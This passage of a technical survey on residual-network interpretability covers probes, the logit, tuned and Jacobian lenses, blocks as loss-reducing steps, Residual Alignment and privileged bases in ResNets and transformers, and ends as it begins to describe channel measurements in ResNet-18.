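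The improvement in probe accuracy is not universal either. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes very wide or deep ResNets in which a long run of layers has nearly the same representation. Probe accuracy hardly improved within such a run. Removing blocks from the end of the middle stage also had little effect on these networks' accuracy, but it did affect networks without such a run. In this case, probing and block removal both indicate that the same blocks contribute little.

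A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe found. Alain and Bengio also probed a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before training it. Its random features reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%.

Probes can also find information that later layers have made harder to reach. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained probes on frozen ResNets and tested them on images unlike those in the networks' original training data, though the probes could learn from examples of the new kind. The best intermediate layer beat the last layer before the classifier by 16.8 percentage points on colored digits, 6.3 on noisy CIFAR-10 images and 1.6 on noisy CIFAR-100 images. For vision transformers, the differences on these datasets ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points. The steady improvement with depth may therefore depend on testing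 with images like those the network was trained on.

Relations between classes seem to become readable earlier than the classes themselves. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) compares the distances between classes in a ResNet-50 with their distances in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Based on each class's average features, the correlation was 0.26 after stage 1, 0.44 after stage 2, 0.62 after stage 3 and 0.61 just before the classifier. The correlation had therefore stopped rising by the end of stage 3, where Alain and Bengio's probe still misclassified half the images.

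### The model's own classifier

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which requires no training, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The post applied it to GPT-2, a language model whose largest version has 48 layers. The last step of that version turns a vector of 1,600 numbers into a score for each of 50,257 tokens. Every layer outputs a vector of the same size, so nostalgebraist applied this step to the intermediate states too. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, but by the middle of the network the predictions were often reasonable, and later layers refined them.

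The post gives two reasons why the lens works. Shortcuts make it easy for a network to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favors many small changes over one large change. One step of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten steps of size 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work, because a network could rotate its coordinates at every layer and still compute the same function, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

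A lens reading that separates the classes is therefore more informative than one that doesn't. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the lens to a transformer that classifies particle jets and reports almost no difference between the two classes through all of the particle attention layers. The paper warns that these layers may still contain class information in a form that the final classifier cannot read. Barez and colleagues point out that even a clear reading is only correlational.

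Nora Belrose and colleagues explain what the lens computes in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Leaving out normalization, the model's final scores are

W·(h_k + F_k + F_{k+1} + … + F_{L−1}) + b,

where h_k is the state before block k and each F is the output of a later block. The logit lens sets all these later outputs to zero. Reading a state with the lens therefore amounts to deleting every block after it, an extreme version of the single-block deletions by Veit and colleagues. The same is true of a post-activation ResNet. Its stream is never negative, so once F is gone, the ReLU after the addition changes nothing.

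Deleting the later blocks can bias the lens's predictions. If those blocks add a similar amount to the stream on every input, the classifier relies on that constant, and the lens removes it. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model, by comparing the lens's average prediction with the model's own. The two differed by around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large model from another family differed by 0.0068 bits.

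The tuned lens corrects for this with the learned vector a, and for changes of coordinates between layers with the learned matrix A. Both are trained to match the model's final output, whether or not that output is correct, so the lens gains less than a probe does from picking up information that the model ignores. To check this causally, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the stream that most influenced the tuned lens, then removed the same directions from the model. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. The tuned lens may still overstate how far a prediction has developed, because A can learn to perform some of the later layers' computation.

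In a ResNet, the tuned lens is closer to an ordinary probe than it is in a language model. Multiplying out its formula gives

W·(A·h + a) + b = (W·A)·h + (W·a + b),

which is a linear probe with P = W·A. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels before the classifier and only 1,000 classes. If the 1,000 weight vectors in W are linearly independent, some A exists for every possible P, so the tuned lens can represent any linear probe. Only the training target is different. In ResNet-18, which has 512 channels for the same 1,000 classes, W does restrict the lens to patterns of scores that the model's own classifier could produce. Belrose and colleagues tested only language models, though they expected the method to work on other kinds of data.

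### Blocks as steps that reduce the loss

In 2017, Jastrzębski and colleagues applied a ResNet's final classifier to its intermediate states to test a more precise version of the idea that blocks refine a prediction. This was three years before the term "logit lens" appeared.

Let loss(h) be the loss that results from applying the final classifier to state h. A block changes h_j to h_j + F_j(h_j). If the change is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

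loss(h_{j+1}) ≈ loss(h_j) + F_j(h_j) · g_j,

where g_j is the gradient of the loss at h_j, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Adding up the blocks from i to the last one gives

loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_i) + Σⱼ F_j(h_j) · g_j.

Training lowers the loss on the left, and it can do so by making the dot products on the right negative. Each block then moves the stream partly against the gradient. Gradient descent similarly moves a network's weights against their gradient during training, but here the blocks change the activations while the network processes a single image.

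Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between F_j and the gradient, which is −1 if the block moves the stream directly against the gradient and 0 if the two are perpendicular. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine was negative for every block in all four of their architectures, and most negative in later blocks. The results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance. For the last block of the ResNet-110, the cosine between the block's output and the loss gradient was around −0.1. Two random directions in the stream's 4,096 dimensions there would typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. A cosine of −0.1 means that only about 1% of the squared length of the block's output lies along the gradient, and the rest has no first-order effect on the loss.

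By the formula, any stack of small blocks that lowers the loss overall should have a negative sum, so the finding that every block contributes is more informative. In the earlier stages, the stream has the wrong number of channels for the classifier, so loss(h_j) is undefined. The gradient for those blocks must be backpropagated through the rest of the network, which makes it a different quantity from the one in the derivation.

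The expansion fails where blocks make large changes, as the first blocks did in the two architectures without shortcut convolutions. Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore describe only the later blocks of these networks as refining a prediction.

They then attached the final classifier after each block of the last stage, which is essentially a logit lens. Accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. To find which images accounted for the improvement, they looked at borderline cases, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. Over the last five blocks of the ResNet-110, overall accuracy stayed about the same, but each block often corrected a substantial share of the images that were borderline after the previous block. At the same time, loss increased on images that were already correct. On the test set, the overall loss rose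 after the last block.

If the last block performs a refinement step, repeating it might refine the prediction further. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the block 20 more times, scaling it down to keep the activations from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but only 51 images on average were borderline, so the gain was about five images out of 10,000.

They also trained a ResNet-110 in which all blocks from the fifth onward in each stage shared their weights. It performed badly at first because the activations exploded, but giving each block its own batch normalization brought the test error to 6.62%. An ordinary ResNet-110, with three times as many parameters, had an error of 6.13%, and a ResNet-38 with about as many parameters as the shared-weight network had an error of 6.99%. Repeating the same block can therefore do much of what separate blocks do,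 though not quite all of it.

The gradient result also holds in transformers. Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, though its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. For comparison, the cosines of random vectors with the same 8.4 million dimensions fell below −0.0006 only 5% of the time. This comparison is lenient because a model's activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than random vectors do.

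### How many states the classifier fits

The classifier expects a fixed number of channels. Jastrzębski and colleagues could use it only in the last stage, and they mention the mismatch of dimensions in an appendix. In their ResNet-110 this was a minor restriction, because the last stage has 18 blocks. In the ResNets that researchers usually download, it rules out nearly the whole network:

| Network | Blocks or layers | With the classifier's width | Intermediate readings |
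|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 | 54 | 18 | 17 |
| Constant-width ResNet of Jastrzębski and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/32 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 48 | 48 | 47 |

Each number in the last column is one less than the number before it because the state after the final block gives the model's actual prediction. ResNet-18 has a single intermediate reading, after block 4.0, and it is identical to the output of the network with block 4.1 deleted, so the lens adds nothing to a deletion experiment.

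The two readings in ResNet-50 also come from the stage whose earlier blocks underestimate the final values, as Greff and colleagues found. The classifier would therefore receive inputs that are too low on average, the kind of bias the tuned lens was designed to remove.

Alain and Bengio's probes avoid the width limit because they are trained separately for each layer. A tuned lens could also avoid it by using a rectangular matrix A, for example one that maps the 256 channels of ResNet-18's stage 3 to the 512 that the classifier expects.

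A newer method gets such a matrix from the model itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. It computes how a small change in an intermediate state would change the final state, averages this over many inputs, and uses the resulting matrix J in place of A:

scores = W·J·h + b, where J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

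The formula again leaves out normalization. If J is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. J does not have to be square. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies the method to models that combine an image encoder with a language model, using a matrix that maps the encoder's states to the language model's final states even where their widths differ. The same calculation is possible in a ResNet, averaging over image positions as well as images. However, the average would combine different patterns of active ReLUs, so J could poorly describe what happens to any single image.

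### A reading at every position

What the lens lacks in depth, it partly makes up for in space. Because spatial averaging and the classifier are both linear apart from a constant, their order doesn't matter. In ResNet-18, with h(k, p) for the value of channel k at position p,

logit(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(c, k) · mean(k) = (1/49) Σₚ [b(c) + Σₖ w(c, k) · h(k, p)].

The expression in square brackets is the classifier applied to a single position. Applying it at all positions gives a 7 × 7 map of scores for each class, and the average of the map is exactly the logit. Researchers call this a class activation map. They usually leave out the constant b(c) and lay the map over the image to show where the evidence for a class is.

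The map shows where the evidence is in the last state, but that evidence may have come from elsewhere in the image. The filter sizes and strides of ResNet-18 give each position in stage 4 a receptive field of 435 × 435 pixels, larger than the whole 224 × 224 image. A high score in one corner could in principle depend on pixels in the opposite corner.

In vision transformers, researchers can make such maps at every depth because these models keep one vector of constant width for each image patch. Most also keep an extra vector, the class token, from which the classifier makes its prediction. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied the classifier to every patch after every block. On average, the correct class ranked higher with depth in all seven models they tested. In the last block of ViT-B/32, it ranked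 first in 61% of patches, although training had never applied the classifier to patches directly. The figure was 52% in a version that averages its patches as a ResNet averages its positions.

The correct class also often ranked first in patches that showed only background. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches in ViT-B/32, the share of patches where the correct class ranked first fell from 61% to 0.12%. So most of the class information in a patch depended on other parts of the image, which is a good reason to interpret ResNet maps with caution too.

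Vilas and colleagues also compared the model's own classifier with trained probes. In some inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately. But when the researchers removed patches in order of their scores, importance scores based on the classifier significantly predicted the effect on accuracy, while probe scores did not. The comparison is not quite even, because the classifier-based scores also used gradients with respect to attention.

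*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the lens to find the first layer where the correct class has the highest score, by applying the classifier to the class token after each layer. In ResNet-18, the same measurement could only give block 4.0 or block 4.1.

### Evenly spaced states

If every block moves the stream a little closer to the right answer, the blocks might all be moving it in the same direction. Li and Papyan tested this by comparing the blocks' Jacobians. The Jacobian J_i of block i is a matrix that describes how the block's contribution to the stream changes when its input changes slightly. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, one for the input and one for the output, and gives each pair a strength called its singular value. The pairs with the largest singular values show which input changes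 the block amplifies most.

Li and Papyan found four regularities, which they call Residual Alignment:

1. The successive states of an image lie on a straight line at equal distances.
2. The top input and output directions of a block align with each other and with those of other blocks.
3. In fully connected networks, the number of large singular values is at most the number of classes.
4. The top singular value falls in inverse proportion to depth, so that it is about 1/i in block i.

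The first follows from the other three, as a case with two classes shows. Suppose that the network is a pre-activation ResNet and that the Jacobians describe its blocks exactly. Each block then has a single important direction u, the same for all blocks, and

h_{i+1} = h_i + (1/i)(u · h_i) u.

Block i multiplies the part of the stream that lies along u by 1 + 1/i, or (i + 1)/i, and leaves the rest alone. From the first state to the k-th, the multipliers are

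2/1 × 3/2 × 4/3 × … × k/(k − 1) = k,

which gives

h_k = h₁ + (k − 1)(u · h₁) u.

Every block adds the same vector, (u · h₁)u. A logit lens would work very well on such a network, because each block would change the class score by the same amount.

Shortcuts appear to be necessary for the alignment. Li and Papyan trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with and without shortcuts, and the top directions of different blocks aligned only in the networks with shortcuts. They used eight blocks because 16-block networks failed to train without shortcuts. The alignment was also absent before training, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

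It is less clear whether this occurs in a standard ImageNet ResNet. Li and Papyan used MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Their convolutional models reached only 87–89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 55–63% on CIFAR-100 and 64–68% on ImageNette, although they describe their models as generalizing well. The ordinary ResNet-110 that Jastrzębski and colleagues trained reached about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100.

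The weight decay is a bigger concern. Li and Papyan set it to 0.1 for convolutional networks, a thousand times the 0.0001 that He and colleagues used for the original ResNets. They say that strong weight decay strengthens the alignment, and their theory suggests why. It replaces the blocks with freely adjustable Jacobians and penalizes the sum of their squared entries. With two classes, one of the best solutions has aligned Jacobians of equal strength, because this produces a given score at the lowest penalty. This is much the same argument that nostalgebraist made for GPT-2. Ordinary weight decay favors this solution far less strongly, so the alignment could also be weaker.

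The regularities hold for Jacobians measured on training images. At the boundary between classes, Li and Papyan observed exponential growth along the line instead of even spacing. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the 1/i pattern held only for roughly the last blocks, while the earlier states were clustered near the start.

Studies disagree about whether transformer language models behave similarly. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) reports that the Jacobians of different layers share their top directions, as in ResNets. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that the top directions of adjacent blocks are largely unrelated, except for partial alignment in the middle layers of one model, OLMo.

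For ResNets with more than one stage, Residual Alignment does not compare blocks across the downsampling block. In the two-stage version, Li and Papyan compared the first eight blocks with one another and the last seven with one another. A direction before the downsampling block that separates these two groups has no direct counterpart after it.

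## 2021–2026: whether blocks share one set of coordinates

Anyone who traces channel 19 through a stage of a ResNet assumes that the channel means roughly the same thing after each block. This assumption can fail in two ways. The network may store its features in directions that mix many channels, so that single channels mean little after any block. Or single channels may be meaningful after every block, but a block may change what they represent, so that channel 19 responds to fur before the block and to wheels after it.

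### Layer similarity without coordinates

An early comparison of ResNets with vision transformers could not detect either problem. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared layers by centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold one layer's activations, with one row per image, and Y those of another layer for the same images. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then show how similar each pair of images looks to each layer. After centering the tables, CKA measures how well they match:

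CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC is, up to a constant, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. If a block rotates the stream by an orthogonal matrix R, Y becomes YR, but YR(YR)ᵀ is still YYᵀ. CKA therefore doesn't change. A block that did nothing except swap channels 19 and 20 would get a perfect score of 1.

Early and late layers were highly similar in the vision transformers but much less so in the ResNets, which showed distinct stages. Raghu and colleagues also divided the size of the signal on the shortcut by the size of the block's output. This ratio was much higher throughout a ViT-B/16 than in a ResNet-50, so ResNet-50's blocks make larger changes relative to what they receive. The researchers also trained vision transformers, but not ResNets, without the shortcuts in one block, and found that the layers before that block had little in common with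 those after it.

### Why a ReLU favors single channels

Testing for shared coordinates requires a method that is sensitive to rotation, and the ReLU itself is. Suppose two channels hold 3 and −1. A ReLU returns 3 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first turns (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2), or about 2.83 and 1.41. Both values are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0. The rotated network therefore computes something different. In a network without nonlinear functions, the next layer could undo any rotation exactly.

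Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of coordinates a ReLU allows. They looked for invertible matrices A with a matching matrix B such that

ReLU(A·x) = B·ReLU(x) for every x.

The only solutions reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. These changes don't affect the network's output if the next layer is adjusted to compensate. No solution mixes channels, so the channels form a privileged basis.

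Shortcuts restrict the choice further. Let P be a matrix that reorders the channels of the stream. A block can adapt its first convolution to read the new order and its second to write in it, which gives

ReLU(P·h + P·F(h)) = P·ReLU(h + F(h)).

The plain shortcut has no weights that could reorder channels, so they leave a block in the same order they entered it. Godfrey and colleagues note that layers joined by shortcuts must share one transformation. Channel 19 therefore keeps its place throughout a stage, although a block can still overwrite its contents. The hidden channels between a block's convolutions can be in a different order in each block. The stream's order can also change at a downsampling block, because the shortcut there has a convolution.

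Experiments confirm that coordinates matter to networks with ReLUs. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) started with a small convolutional network without shortcuts that classified CIFAR-10 with 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated the first layer's output before its ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Despite the retraining, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights.

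Godfrey and colleagues tested how the ReLU on the stream affects the interpretability of single channels. They used network dissection, which counts the channels that match a human-labeled concept, such as a texture or an object. Mixing the channels by a rotation reduced this count in a standard ResNet-50. Mixed directions were as interpretable as single channels in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU after the addition and in a ConvNeXt, which also lacks this ReLU. The case for studying single channels of the stream is therefore good in post-activation ResNets and weaker in pre-activation ones.

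The strength of the effect should depend on how often the ReLU clips. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, count a ReLU channel as "used" only if its input crosses zero on the data and the next layer reads its output. A ReLU whose input is always positive passes it through unchanged, which favors no coordinates. He and colleagues observed that the ReLU after the addition often has nothing to clip in moderately deep ResNets. Some channels of the stream may therefore be more privileged than others.

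Training does not produce the same channels every time. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20s from different random starting weights and matched their channels as well as possible. The correlation between matched channels stayed nearly constant as network width increased up to 32-fold, and at all but the narrowest widths it was lower than between two untrained networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that ResNet-20s trained from different starting points align better in their own channels than after a rotation, with alignment decreasing gradually as the rotation grows. Channels therefore correspond across networks more than arbitrary directions do, but far from perfectly. A privileged channel can also carry several features in superposition.

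### Unexpected axes in transformers

Researchers expected the residual stream in transformers to have no privileged basis. Apart from a small effect of layer normalization, nothing acts on its coordinates one by one, so rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it gives the same function. If feature directions were arbitrary, a feature of size s would be spread over all d coordinates, with about s/√d on each, or about s/36 when d = 1,280.

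Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why trained models don't look like this. Tim Dettmers had found that some coordinates in large language models have values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached absolute values above 6.

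To avoid relying on a threshold, they used kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution is dominated by extreme values. For a stream vector with coordinates x₁ to x_d, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

kurtosis = (1/d) Σᵢ ((xᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴.

If one of ten channels has the value 10 and the other nine have 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3. The active channel is 3 standard deviations above the mean and contributes 3⁴ = 81. The others are a third of a standard deviation below it and contribute 1/81 each. The kurtosis is (81 + 9/81)/10, or about 8.1. With one active channel out of 512, the number in stage 4 of ResNet-18, the kurtosis would be about 510.

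A random rotation gives such a vector a random direction without changing its length. In a high-dimensional space, the coordinates of a randomly oriented vector look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis that is well above 3 in the original coordinates and drops to 3 after a random rotation is therefore evidence of a privileged basis, and the 200-million-parameter model showed this pattern. A kurtosis of 3 in the original coordinates is weaker evidence against a privileged basis, because features with Gaussian activations could produce that value even in a privileged basis.

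Elhage and colleagues then ruled out possible causes. They replaced layer normalization with a version of RMSNorm that divides the whole vector by its root mean square and multiplies it by a single learned number, so it works the same way in any rotated coordinates. The extreme values remained. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, they rotated the trained model's weights, which hardly changed its loss. They also trained models with fixed random rotations built in wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. These models performed as well as the original, and their streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

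The main remaining candidate cause was the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Its steps therefore depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues tentatively identified Adam as the cause. In a follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter language model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which has no such scaling. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

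In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) explains mathematically why Adam's results can depend on the choice of coordinates. Some weights affect a model only through the product UVᵀ of two matrices, which stays the same if both are multiplied by the same rotation Q. Singh proves that gradient descent reaches the same product whether it starts from the original or the rotated matrices, while Adam generally does not. This is because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring before a rotation gives a different result from squaring after it. In an experiment with attention weights, two equivalent copies of a transformer diverged at the first step of training with Adam.

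Adam cannot explain any privileged basis in ordinary ResNets, because He and colleagues trained theirs with SGD. The ReLU is the obvious alternative, and batch normalization, which treats each channel separately during training, may contribute.

The rotation tests also show that a transformer's layers need common coordinates even without a privileged basis, when no single coordinate is special. The transformer works equally well if all its layers switch to a rotated stream together, but rotating the stream for one layer alone would break it.

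### The same tests on ResNets

George Ogden's undated blog post *Residual Streams* was an early attempt to apply these tests to ResNets. It compares ResNets of several sizes with the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Ogden starts with the channel in the last stage of ResNet-50 that contributes most to the goldfish class. He follows its visualizations from block to block and describes it as becoming steadily more goldfish-like. This is only one channel, from the stage nearest the classifier, and Ogden calls the exploration that produced it fairly arbitrary.

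Ogden also removed increasing numbers of blocks, starting from either the beginning or the end of the network. Removing blocks from the end did less damage, and accuracy fell significantly only after many were gone. Ogden's explanation is that removing an early block gives every later block an unfamiliar input, and each may magnify the error. A later block may also depend on information that no earlier block has written.

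Removing blocks from the end of a ResNet amounts to applying the logit lens, so the network's tolerance of their removal is some evidence that blocks in the last stage share coordinates.

Accuracy changed sharply whenever the removal reached a downsampling block. The input to such a block has the wrong shape for the next one, and Ogden does not explain what replaces the removed block, so part of the drop could depend on that choice. Ogden could not explain similarly sharp drops at layer 20 of RoBERTa-large and layer 9 of RoBERTa-base, since all layers in these models have the same architecture. Unlike in the other blocks, most of the change in the stream at downsampling blocks came from the block's own output rather than the shortcut, and features before the block did not align with those after it.

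Ogden found few channels with outliers early in the image models and many more towards the end, with the largest jumps where the number of channels changed. He attributes this to a shift from generic features, such as curves, to specific ones, such as dog ears. A simpler factor is that ResNet-50 has eight times as many channels in stage 4 as in stage 1, so the number of channels with outliers could rise even if the proportion stayed the same.

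Kurtosis was high in the original coordinates and about 3 after a random rotation in both ResNets and language models, though it was lower in large image models. This supports a privileged basis, but in a ResNet, ReLU clipping alone can produce high kurtosis, even if channels don't match recognizable features. If the values before a ReLU follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, with no feature in any particular channel, setting the negative values to zero raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 5.4. Untrained ResNets would be a useful control, but the post doesn't include any.

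PyTorch's standard ResNets apply the ReLU after the addition, whereas Ogden writes that image models apply it immediately before, and that this creates the privileged basis. The correct order strengthens the argument for a privileged basis, because the ReLU acts on the whole stream and not just on what the latest block adds to it.

Ogden also trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 on ImageNet for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), using SGD and replacing batch normalization with RMSNorm. Accuracy was reasonable, but the networks were much more fragile when blocks were missing. Their kurtosis remained high even without Adam or per-channel normalization, which suggests that the ReLU is the cause, though Ogden did not train a version without it.

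Ogden also tested the optimizer's effect by training four versions of a small transformer on Wikipedia for one epoch, with and without momentum and weight decay, but the results were inconclusive. The version with neither came closest to a kurtosis of 3 but departed from it in the final layer. With momentum only, kurtosis rose and then fell below 3 in the last three layers. Ogden describes the model as small and undertrained and leaves the question to others. The post is an informal study that presents its results as charts, and its findings on ResNets are best treated as tentative. Deletion experiments by Veit and colleagues independently support its claim about the importance of downsampling blocks.

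### Why neighboring blocks stay aligned

If later blocks have to use the coordinates of earlier ones, fixing the first few blocks should influence all the others. Brown and colleagues tested this by training a ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10, copying its first blocks into a second network, freezing them and training the rest from new random weights. Freezing just two blocks made the later channels of the two networks match much better than freezing none. It also made it easier to join the early part of one network to the late part of the other with no translation in between. Vision transformers behaved similarly.

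In a ResNet-20, removing the ReLU after the addition made little difference to this effect. The shortcut may therefore be enough to pass on a choice of coordinates, whether or not those coordinates are privileged. However, the ReLUs inside the blocks remained.

In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) looked for shared coordinates in the weights. They used the singular value decomposition of each layer's weight matrix to find its strongest input direction, v₁, and the corresponding output direction, u₁. They then computed the absolute cosine between the v₁ vectors of each pair of neighboring layers and averaged over the pairs. An average of 1 means all layers respond most strongly to the same direction. Random directions in d dimensions give about √(2/(πd)), or 0.05 for 256 dimensions.

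Most of their experiments used a small network for handwritten digits with 16 layers, each computing h' = h + ReLU(W·h) on a stream of 256 numbers. They varied the shortcut and the activation function:

| Shortcut | Activation function | Test accuracy | Alignment of v₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ReLU | 97.6% | 0.96 |
| Yes | Nonlinear, but the same in all rotated coordinates | 95.7% | 0.44 |
| Yes | None | 90.9% | 0.26 |
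| No | ReLU | 72.7% | 0.36 |
| No | None | 70.6% | 0.04 |

Jeong and colleagues explain this with two mechanisms. The first is that shortcuts give neighboring layers similar training signals. Each layer's derivative is I + F′, so the error signal at one layer is the signal at the next plus a correction. The gradients of neighboring weight matrices had an alignment of 0.95 before the first update. The alignment of the weights themselves rose from 0.04 to 0.96 as they accumulated these gradients. Li and Papyan had found that shortcuts were necessary for Jacobians to align.

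The second mechanism keeps the weights from drifting apart again. Consider two layers with shortcuts but no activation function, and write T₁ = I + W₁ and T₂ = I + W₂. Their combined effect is T₂T₁. For any invertible matrix M,

(T₂M⁻¹)(M·T₁) = T₂T₁,

so the coordinates between the two layers can change at no cost to the output. The gradient never pushes the weights in these free directions, but nothing resists movement along them either, and Adam's updates do move that way. With a ReLU in each layer, rotating one layer relative to the next changes the output, so training resists it.

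The drift was visible in a run without activation functions that started from very small weights. Alignment fell from 0.99 after one epoch to about 0.19 by epoch 15. When the researchers removed the free component from every update, alignment stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 during the period when it had collapsed in the unmodified run. This is good evidence that the drift caused the collapse, although it comes from single runs of a very simple network.

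Alignment also depends on how sharply the activation function bends at zero. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a constant instead of setting them to zero. Alignment was 0.91 with a constant of 0.1, 0.53 with 0.5 and 0.19 with 0.7. All of these functions allow the same changes of coordinates, so the theory of Godfrey and colleagues does not distinguish between them. This again suggests that a ReLU on a ResNet's stream does less to keep the blocks in the same coordinates if it rarely sets values to zero.

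Alignment followed a similar ranking in a three-stage convolutional network on CIFAR-10: 0.67 with shortcuts and ReLU, 0.38 without shortcuts and 0.18 without activation functions. Accuracy also fell, from 88% to 75% and 36%, so poor training could explain some of the difference. Accuracy is an unlikely explanation in the digit experiments, where two networks with nearly equal accuracy (97.0% and 96.5%) had alignments of 0.85 and 0.19.

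### Alignment in ResNet-50

Jeong and colleagues also compared neighboring blocks within each stage of a pretrained ResNet-50. The table lists a block's three convolutions and, for comparison, the two layers of the MLP in a ViT-Base.

| Weights | Role | Input directions (v₁) | Output directions (u₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first 1 × 1 | Reads the stream | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, 3 × 3 | Internal | 0.09 | 0.23 |
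| ResNet-50, last 1 × 1 | Writes to the stream | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| ViT-Base, first MLP layer | Reads the stream | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| ViT-Base, second MLP layer | Writes to the stream | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Shared stream coordinates would produce this contrast between 0.59 and 0.09. The first convolutions of neighboring blocks take the same channels as input, whereas the arrangement of hidden channels can differ from block to block.

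For the convolutions that read the stream, alignment rose from 0.35 in stage 1 to 0.45, 0.73 and 0.83 in stages 2, 3 and 4. Chance levels were between 0.02 and 0.05. The values for stages 1 and 4 each rest on only one pair of blocks. Both stages have three blocks, and the first can't be compared with the other two because it reads the previous stage's channels, so its input direction has a different number of dimensions.

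ResNet-50's blocks do not appear to write in a common direction. Their output alignment of 0.03 is at chance level, while the corresponding layers of the vision transformer reach 0.49. Jeong and colleagues suggest that batch normalization may absorb the output structure, but they leave the question open. Because batch normalization rescales each channel after the last convolution, the convolution's weights alone do not give the direction in which a block writes. Merging the batch normalization into the convolution before measuring alignment would be a simple check.

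Even perfect alignment between the reading directions would not show that a direction represents the same feature across blocks. Suppose two neighboring blocks have identical v₁ vectors and both read channel 19 most strongly. The first block may still replace the fur signal in that channel with one for wheels before the second block reads it. A block's weights determine which directions it reads, but the signal along those directions depends on what earlier blocks have written.

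The measurement also covers only one direction per layer, and that direction may combine hundreds of channels. A cosine of 0.59 corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees, so even the strongest directions differ considerably. In the digit network, v₁ had an alignment of 0.96, but the average over all directions, weighted by strength, was only 0.25. Most of what the layers read could therefore change from one layer to the next while the leading direction stayed the same. Testing whether channel 19 still responds to fur requires running images through the network and comparing the channel's activations before and after each block.

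## 2024–2025: how ResNet18 channels change from block to block

Longon ran this comparison on torchvision's pretrained ResNet-18 in 2024, covering 1,856 channels in seven of the network's eight blocks. Chu and colleagues had inspected photographs for ten channels, which would be slow for a whole network. Longon instead used feature visualization to generate images for each channel, then numerically compared how the channel responded to them.

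### Three points in a block

Longon measures each channel at three points in a block:

- I is the input, the value that the shortcut brings to the addition. In an ordinary block, this is the previous block's output. In a downsampling block, it is the output of the convolution and batch normalization on the shortcut.
- B is the block's own output before the sum, called F(h) in the equations above.
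- O is the result after the sum and the ReLU, so O = ReLU(I + B).

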